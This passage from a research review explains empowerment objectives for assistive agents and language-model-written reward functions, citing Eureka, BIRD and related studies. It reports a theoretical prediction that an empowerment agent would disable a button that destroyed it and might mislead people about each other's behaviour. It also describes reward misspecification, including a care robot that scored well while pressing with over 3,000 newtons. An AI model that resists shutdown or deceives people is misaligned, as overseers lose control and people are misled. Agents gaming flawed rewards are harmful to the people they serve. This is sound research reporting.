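J is the partner's expected return, averaged over all the reward functions they might have and scaled between 0 and 1. β measures how reliably the partner picks better actions, and e is about 2.718. The result holds when the discount factor is close enough to 1, so that the agent looks far ahead.

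The proof has two main steps. First, over a long enough horizon, the direct effect of any one action fades, so the action carries information about the distant future only through what it reveals about the partner's goal. Second, a partner whose choices barely affect their reward will choose almost at random, whatever their goal, so their actions reveal little about it. High empowerment therefore implies that the partner's choices make a difference to their reward.

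With competence β = 10 and empowerment E = 0.25, the partner's average return is at least 0.27 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14. Quadrupling E doubles this minimum. With β = 100 and the same empowerment, the minimum is only 0.014, so the guarantee is weakest for the most competent partners. The actual return can also fall while the minimum rises, as long as it stays above the minimum.

The proof assumes that every way of spreading value over the possible states is equally likely. In a kitchen, this means a partner is as likely to want an onion in a particular corner as a finished soup. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would require a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want, and a designer would have to know which states those are. The proof also assumes that the partner can eventually reach any state, which excludes lasting damage such as a broken plate.

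In a harder version of Du and colleagues' grid, with up to ten blocks, the new method did much better than the older proxy, which did worse than an agent acting at random. The next table shows average rewards in Overcooked, where the partner was a program that imitates people.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' proxy | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
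| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The older methods are a weak comparison because neither clearly beat the random agent in any kitchen. The new agent beat it by 21% to 40%, but in Coordination Ring its lead was less than one soup every two games, at the usual 20 points per soup.

In one recorded game from that kitchen, the agent behaved considerately although nobody had written a reward for it. The agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. The agent needs to observe each of its partner's actions, and Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people.

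### Finishing only the predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a person types. Such assistants often start a long block of code well, then make a decision the programmer disagrees with. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop.

The method cuts each finished program in the training data at a random point and uses a language model to calculate how likely the next tokens are. It keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above 2^−η, where the designer chooses η, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that text.

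If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their combined probability is 0.95 after the first token, then 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With η = 0.32, the cutoff is 0.80 and the assistant learns to stop after two tokens. With η = 4, the cutoff is 0.06 and it learns to write all four. Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 in their simulations and, after a pilot study, η = 4 with real people.

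The link to empowerment is that a token's influence can't exceed its unpredictability, so a programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write predictable text. But unpredictable text doesn't always have much influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant may stop where the programmer has nothing important to decide.

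In the simulations, another language model played the programmer. With one of the three assistants tested, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant with suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
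| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, but people accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, about 17 each compared with 21. They may have liked Empower simply because it interrupted less. The simulations give some evidence against this explanation, because an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens had a similar acceptance rate with two of the models but led to fewer correct programs. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which differ from most everyday code.

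Other researchers have used empowerment to evaluate language models rather than to train them. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate an agent's own influence from records of its runs. According to Ellis and colleagues, this estimate correlated strongly with how well agents did at web tasks.

### When the partner wants one thing finished

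Finishing a task often means giving up other options. A lander on the ground can no longer go anywhere else. When Du and colleagues made c too large, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing.

If the weight c on empowerment is too large, hovering forever can be worth more than landing. Suppose hovering keeps 2 bits of empowerment available on every step, the discount factor is 0.99, and a landing earns 100 points and ends the game. Hovering forever is then worth 2c / (1 − 0.99) = 200c, which is more than landing whenever c is above 0.5. Du and colleagues chose 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots. Choosing c poses the same difficulty as choosing α for a human reward, because there is no natural way to convert bits of influence into points.

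Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. An agent could keep options open while it is unsure what its partner wants, then help with a particular goal once the evidence is strong. The agent would again need a list of goals, but a mistake in the list would do less harm if the agent went back to keeping options open when its partner got stuck.

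### Switches that nobody needs

Empowerment also depends on what counts as a different state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where this leads an agent to make a bad choice. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The agent can enable either the controls that lead to the goals or a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about.

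With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing on each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, the person can reach one of the four goals on one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the board, which leaves the person unable to reach any goal.

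Ruiz-Serra et al. say the methods of Du et al. and Myers et al. both have this problem when a person controls more details than they have goals. Their figures suggest that effective empowerment would avoid it. A person who only pursues goals ignores the switches, so the board gives them no effective empowerment. The useful controls give them 2 bits, because their actions reveal which of the four goals they have.

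Another weakness of effective empowerment is that it doesn't measure whether controls do what people expect. Suppose someone rewires a lift so that the second-floor button leads to the third floor and vice versa. The buttons still determine the floor, so the mutual information is unchanged, but anyone who trusts the labels ends up in the wrong place. People would soon learn to press the other button, but adapting would be harder in a system with hundreds of controls.

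The horizon also affects whether an agent helps. If the partner in the four-cell room stands away from the door and the horizon is one step, they can reach three cells whether the door is open or locked, so an agent has no reason to open it. Myers and colleagues' guarantee requires a discount factor near 1, while their standard agent used 0.9. A designer must also decide what counts as one action. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) distinguishes the influence of a single action from that of a skill, such as walking to another room.

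### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to fix the measure by counting the goals a person can attain. For each possible goal g, C_g is the discounted probability that the person would attain it if they tried. The person's power is

log₂ (sum of C_g^ζ over all goals),

where ζ is above 1, so that reliable options count for more. They recommend ζ = 2. The board of switches gets the lowest possible score because every C_g is zero.

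The measure also accounts for human error. If the partner in the four-cell room can reach each cell with certainty, their power is 2 bits. If opening the door makes nine cells available but confuses the partner so much that they reach the one they want only 60% of the time, their power falls to log₂ (9 × 0.6²) = 1.70 bits, so the agent should leave the door shut. For people who choose between options with reliability β, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about six when β = 2 and ζ = 2.

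The agent no longer has to infer its partner's goal, but the designer must supply the set of possible goals and a model of how people act on each one. An error in that model could make the agent confidently wrong here as well. Heitzig and Potham also predict that their agent would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if that helped them reach their goals. These predictions come from small theoretical examples, not from trained agents.

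### Harm to a bystander

An agent that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. For example, a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving meeting rooms for a manager leaves fewer for everyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 random layouts of a 5-by-5 grid. Each layout contained a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one.

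In each layout, they trained one assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows how often each assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random did. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
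| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

So empowerment isn't the only method that harms the bystander. The two methods differed significantly only in the last two rows, where goal inference harmed the bystander more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The empowerment assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for those movements.

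The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game, which happened under empowerment but not under goal inference. Others built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it.

In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Goal inference made the bystander's loss worse. An assistant that raises the user's empowerment has at least some reason to keep the corner accessible, since the user might go there.

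The percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which will sometimes free a trapped bystander by moving a box. An assistant that leaves the box alone can therefore count as harmful even if the bystander would have been just as trapped without any assistant. The definition also counts any loss as harm, however small. The measure covers only the bystander's own position three steps ahead, so it misses the loss of anything further away until the bystander gets closer to it.

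Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 other layouts. Assistants that served only the user had harmed the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and did not significantly change it in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

A plain sum also allows one person's gain to outweigh another's loss. If the user and the bystander have 2 bits each, a change that gives them 4 and 1 raises the sum from 4 to 5. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power as

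P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people).

With ξ = 1, the same change lowers P from 1 to 0.83, so the agent would avoid it, but with ξ = 0.1 the change raises P. The designer's choice of ξ therefore determines how much a bystander may lose for the user's benefit.

### What the designer still chooses

A designer who uses empowerment doesn't have to specify what the partner likes, but must specify which parts of the world the partner should be able to influence. In Honor of Kings, including only the position of the partner's hero would encourage an agent to clear enemies from the partner's path. Including gold as well would encourage it to leave monsters for the partner to kill. Neither would give it a reason to set up a double kill, which players enjoy. Choosing the right things to include takes much of the same knowledge of the game as writing a human reward.

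The designer also chooses the horizon over which empowerment is measured, how much weight it gets relative to the task reward, and whose empowerment counts. Myers and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of their objective would produce an agent that reduces its target's influence.

Empowerment does cover one goal that the hand-written rewards left out, which is to let the patient take part in the meal. A robot that feeds the patient regardless of what they do would score poorly, because it leaves them little influence. But a robot that turned the patient's slightest twitch into a full movement of the spoon would score well, even though the patient would be doing almost none of the lifting.

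## Having language models write the reward

A designer who builds an assistant around empowerment still has to program the measure and set its weight. Language models can write this kind of code from a plain description, and researchers have used them to generate, test and revise whole reward functions with little human work. The method is good at finding rewards that raise a given score, but for a human reward, someone first has to supply a score that reflects what the partner wants.

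### From a description to a trained agent

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the loop that most later methods follow:

1. The designer describes the task in a sentence or two. The language model also receives the parts of the simulator's code that list what a reward can refer to, such as the position of a fingertip.
2. The model writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka asked GPT-4 for 16 at a time.
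3. The system discards programs that don't run.
4. It trains a separate agent on each remaining reward.
5. It scores each agent on the task, for example by how often the agent succeeds.
6. It keeps the reward whose agent scored highest and returns it to the model, with a record of how each term changed during training. The model then writes a new batch of variations, and the loop goes back to step 3.

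People who design rewards by trial and error follow the same steps on a smaller scale. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four rewards each, while one Eureka search tries up to 80 over five rounds.

One published example shows what the revisions look like. A robot hand has to turn an object, and an early version of the reward adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which rewards the hand for keeping away. The revised version uses exp(−10 × distance), which is worth 1 when a finger touches the object and 0.37 at 10 centimetres. Another revision adds a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5 units:

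penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

This penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. Above the limit, the penalty therefore shrinks as the hand spins the object faster. The loop has no step that checks for this. It keeps any reward whose agent scores well, even if one of the reward's terms does the opposite of what its name suggests.

Ma, Liang and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, against rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks. The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which favoured the experts. But Eureka ran five searches per task, covering up to 400 rewards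 in total, and chose among them using the same score that decided the comparison.

### Eight rewards for pressing a button

The October 2026 study *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows one round of Eureka on a task where a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks, and the system trained an agent on each for a million steps. The best agent pressed the button in 89% of trials, and the worst never pressed it. Eureka kept the best reward, which had terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred, and the model revised it using the record of those terms.

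The method depends on trying many rewards because a single attempt is unreliable. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) found in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that the average candidate fails. If one reward in five works, the chance that at least one works is 83% in a batch of eight and 97% in a batch of 16.

The system also has to recognise which reward is good. That was easy here because the simulator records whether the arm has pressed the button. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that Eureka can improve a reward, but a person has to define good performance. In their system, a language model derives the measures of success from a description of the task, and the results were comparable to Eureka's or better. No simulator records whether a person felt helped, so a designer who relies on such measures for an assistant has to trust that the model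 understood what the partner wanted.

### Adding a preference to the task reward

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to a human reward. It keeps an existing task reward and uses a language model to write extra terms that express a user's preference about how the agent does the task. This has the same structure as the combined objective G + α·G_H, except that the model writes the second part and sets its scale.

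The agents make decisions at two levels. The upper level picks the next subtask, such as fetching an egg, and the lower level picks the movements. A user's preference can apply to either level.

| Task | Preferred order of subtasks | Preferred way of doing them |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: deliver food and medical supplies | Finish one type before starting the other | Avoid danger zones while carrying supplies |
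| iTHOR: move apples and eggs to a sink | Alternate between the two | Keep away from a stool when handling eggs |
| Kitchen: make a salad | Chop the ingredients in a given order | – |

An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't express some of these preferences. Suppose one apple and one egg are in the sink and the agent is about to fetch another apple or egg. To alternate, it should fetch an egg if the apple came last and an apple if the egg came last. The state is the same in both cases, so an ordinary reward can't distinguish them. Qian and colleagues solve this by making the reward for choosing a subtask also depend on the previous subtask.

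The language model's prompt contains the task description, the rough size of the task reward, the relevant code, the lists of subtasks and actions, the user's preference, and advice on writing rewards. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards for each setting, eight in each of three separate trials. A program removed those that had errors or referred to information the agent doesn't have. The researchers then trained agents on the rest and kept those that still completed the task. Unlike Eureka, this procedure has no score for the preference itself, so a reward based on a misinterpretation of that preference can pass every check.

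To evaluate the agents afterwards, the researchers wrote their own reward for each preference. The table shows how many of the remaining agents satisfied the preferences perfectly. The last column is for agents trained directly on expert-written two-level rewards.

| Task | Task reward only | Model's ordinary rewards | Model's two-level rewards | Experts' two-level rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
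| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69% | 80% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10% | 93% | 100% |

The two-level rewards worked far better, even in the kitchen, where an ordinary reward could in principle express the preference. In iTHOR, the ordinary rewards penalised the agent for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an egg, so the agent didn't avoid the stool on the way.

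These percentages exclude the candidates that failed earlier. The 69% for Rescue World matches 9 of 13 agents, so only about 9 of the original 24 candidates (38%) led to an agent that did the task exactly as the user wanted. For the kitchen, the figure is 13 of 24 (54%), so in both domains someone still has to identify the candidates that work.

Thirty people recruited online then watched videos of the agents, half of them for Rescue World and half for the kitchen. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the written preference. In Rescue World, agents with two-level rewards averaged 4.64 overall, compared with 3.46 for those with ordinary rewards. Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar, and most of the difference came from the order of deliveries (4.76 versus 2.42). In the kitchen, the average ratings for the order of chopping were 4.47 versus 1.70.

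A language model can often turn a clearly stated preference into a reward that works. But the researchers wrote the preferences themselves, and each was a single rule that anyone could check by watching the agent. The agents worked alone, and participants judged whether an agent followed the rule, not whether they would have liked working with it.

The designers contributed expertise too. They supplied the list of subtasks, the rewards for completing each one, and the division of the preference into two levels. In iTHOR, they added the typical length of a subtask to the prompt only because they had already found, when writing rewards by hand, that the scale of the reward strongly affected whether the agent alternated between apples and eggs. A subtask there can take about 30 steps, so a penalty of 1 point per step can add up to 30 points and outweigh a bonus of 10 for choosing the right subtask.

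### Two cooks and one score

A partner who acts at the same time makes the agent's learning harder. Urgun and Gungor had a language model write bonuses for two agents learning together in Overcooked, the cooking game from the section on training with many partners. The system added these bonuses to the shared task reward, and they could differ between the two agents. The model wrote four candidates in each of two rounds.

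Between rounds, the model received the scores and three measures of how the cooks worked together: how strongly their actions depended on each other, whether they tended to earn bonuses at the same time, and how evenly the bonuses were divided.

| Kitchen | Points with the task reward only | Points after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 153 |
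| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 381 |

In Forced Coordination, the cooks work in separate areas and can make soup only if one passes items to the other. The later rewards for this layout divided the bonuses more evenly between the cooks, which probably helped both learn their part of the handover.

Urgun and Gungor compared agents that received the language model's bonuses with agents that received none. They didn't test whether the model's bonuses were better than those Carroll and colleagues had already written by hand for this game.

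The experiment selected rewards only by the points their agents earned from finished soups, so a reward couldn't win just because its agents collected bonuses without cooking. But as with Hidden-Utility Self-Play, satisfying a partner's wish earns no credit unless it produces more soup. Both cooks were programs, so the experiment had no human partner whose wishes could differ from the score.

### A person's comments after each round

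Good sportsmanship is closer to what people want from a partner, but it is hard to score. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write rewards for a driver in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The driver was supposed to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport, and the search for rewards had no numerical score for success.

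In each of four rounds, the language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. It chose the five using a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with earlier preferences. A second model, which can process video, then compared every pair of agents using recordings and driving data. One of the researchers watched the winning agent and wrote comments for the next round.

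The researchers repeated the whole search ten times and tried two variations. They compared the results with GT Sophy, an agent that beats top human players and was trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. A new agent qualified only if it spent no more time colliding or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents.

| Search | Agents that qualified | Agents that finished higher than GT Sophy |
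|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Without a person's comments, most agents drove too roughly to qualify, so a little human feedback made a large difference. With only those few comments, the system replaced much of the work of writing the reward. The commenter was one of the researchers and knew both the game and the method, which may have helped.

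The models were better at comparing agents than at commenting on them. Ten people familiar with the game judged pairs of agents and agreed with each other 79% of the time. The video model agreed with them 74% of the time, but only 63% when it had video and no driving data. The coefficient probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to be clearly better than guessing and each search collected at most 40.

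Choosing the weights remained difficult. Every generated reward included terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and almost all would have closely matched the best one with different weights. The researchers reweighted two poor rewards to closely match the best one and retrained the agents. One agent improved, while the other finished higher but collided more often.

### Has reward engineering ended?

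In *The End of Reward Engineering*, a position paper from January 2026, Su, Sun and Yu argue that designers of multi-agent systems will soon state their goals in ordinary language instead of writing numerical rewards by hand. They reason that language preserves more of what people mean, that a language model can revise a reward when agents misbehave, and that people can read and check a goal written in words. They also claim that such goals are inherently better aligned with what people intend.

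The paper draws its evidence mostly from single-agent work such as Eureka. It acknowledges that there are few multi-agent demonstrations, that models sometimes write plausible but unsafe rewards, and that language is ambiguous. An instruction to cooperate, for example, could mean sharing resources, keeping out of the way or actively helping. The paper proposes five experiments to test its claims but reports no results from them.

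*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests the methods more broadly, though only on single robots, not teams. It introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs different versions of the loop under the same conditions, and compares six published methods on 21 tasks. For most methods, each search trained 40 agents, and the language model was Claude Opus 5, which is far more capable than the GPT-4 that Eureka originally used.

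REvolve did best overall, and the other methods were hard to rank. REvolve was designed to rank rewards by people's preferences, but for this comparison the researchers used its automated version, which ranks them by a numerical score. BIRD therefore doesn't test how much human feedback would have helped.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

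- keeping the version of each agent that did best under its own reward during training
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by whether agents succeeded at the task
- showing the model its last four exchanges

Feedback on the separate terms of a reward was not among them. In the original Eureka experiments, removing this feedback lowered the average score by 28.6% on one group of tasks. The difference may come from the newer language model or the different tasks, but it suggests a feature that helps in one setting may not help in another.

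This is a reason for caution about newer additions to the loop. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, keeps a pool of reusable reward terms and returns to an earlier pool when a round makes things worse. It reports improvements of 25.2% on movement tasks and 6.6% on handling objects over earlier methods. BIRD did not include MLREF.

### A high score at 3,000 newtons

A better search finds agents with higher scores, but people may not like what those agents do. In BIRD, one robot trained to scratch an itch in Assistax, the simulator of physical care, earned at least 75% of the available task reward. At one point, it also pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The simulator's default preferred range only goes up to 3.5 newtons.

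This result is possible even though the task reward includes a term for contact force, because the reward is added up over a trial of 1,000 steps. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, a single step at 3,000 newtons lowers the total by at most 0.1% of the maximum, but a patient would judge the whole trial by that step. Any other force that earns nothing for a step lowers the total just as much.

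The robot did poorly on Assistax's human reward, which scores speed and force against the person's preferences. The search had not used this reward. Including it in the score would probably have ruled the robot out, but the designer would then be relying on a reward that specialists wrote by hand.

The researchers also compared the benchmark's scores with human ratings of how completely the robot had done its task in 257 video clips.

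| Simulator | Clips | Correlation with the benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm handling objects | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo: simple moving bodies | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax: physical care | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: a humanoid walking or crawling | 67 | 0.26 |

The study had only two raters, both of them study authors. The 95% confidence interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76, so the true relationship in care tasks could be anything from absent to strong.

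The low figure for Assistax doesn't show that the benchmark was wrong, because the camera was too far away for raters to see whether the tool was touching the right place. The care robots often reached the person and held a plausible pose, and raters gave them an average of 0.45 for completion on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark gave them 0.24. In HumanoidBench, the scores themselves were misleading. A simple script that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards earned about as much reward as the best trained walkers.

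Replacing the raters with a video-capable model would not solve this. Claude Opus 5 judged poor agents about as accurately as people did, but its average error on high-scoring agents was about 0.42, compared with 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets its least reliable feedback when the agents are good.

### Preferences that go without saying

Language models remove much of the programming from reward design. The designer doesn't have to write the formula, guess every weight or work out in advance how the rewards will add up, because the system can train an agent on a reward and discard the reward if the agent scores badly. This helps with the mistakes that Booth and colleagues saw people make in Hungry-Thirsty, where the score was known.

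People's knowledge is useful even when they write poor rewards. In some experiments, Ma, Liang and colleagues started Eureka from a human-written reward. On every task they tried, the result was better than both the human reward and Eureka's usual one, even where the human reward was bad. They suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them. For example, a carer may know that pressure on fragile skin matters but not how to weigh it against speed.

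The carer still has to state conditions that people usually leave unsaid. For example, someone who asks another person to scratch an itch doesn't add that the scratching shouldn't injure them. If a language model writes the reward from the request alone, it may omit that condition, and a score based on the same request won't reveal the omission. Asking the model to list possible harms might help, but someone would still have to decide which of them matter to the patient and how much.

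People may find a preference easier to describe after seeing an agent violate it. Ma, Liang and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid learn to run and type corrections after each round, with no numerical score. They showed 20 other people videos of this runner and of one that Eureka had trained to get the highest score. A large majority preferred the runner trained with the corrections, which was slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

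A video shows an unstable gait, but it may not show the force on a patient's arm. In BIRD, some camera views hid the outcome that the video model was supposed to judge, and some task descriptions were inaccurate. People discovered the camera problem only by looking at the clips. To correct the scratching robot, a person would need to see a force reading next to the video and know how much force that patient could tolerate.
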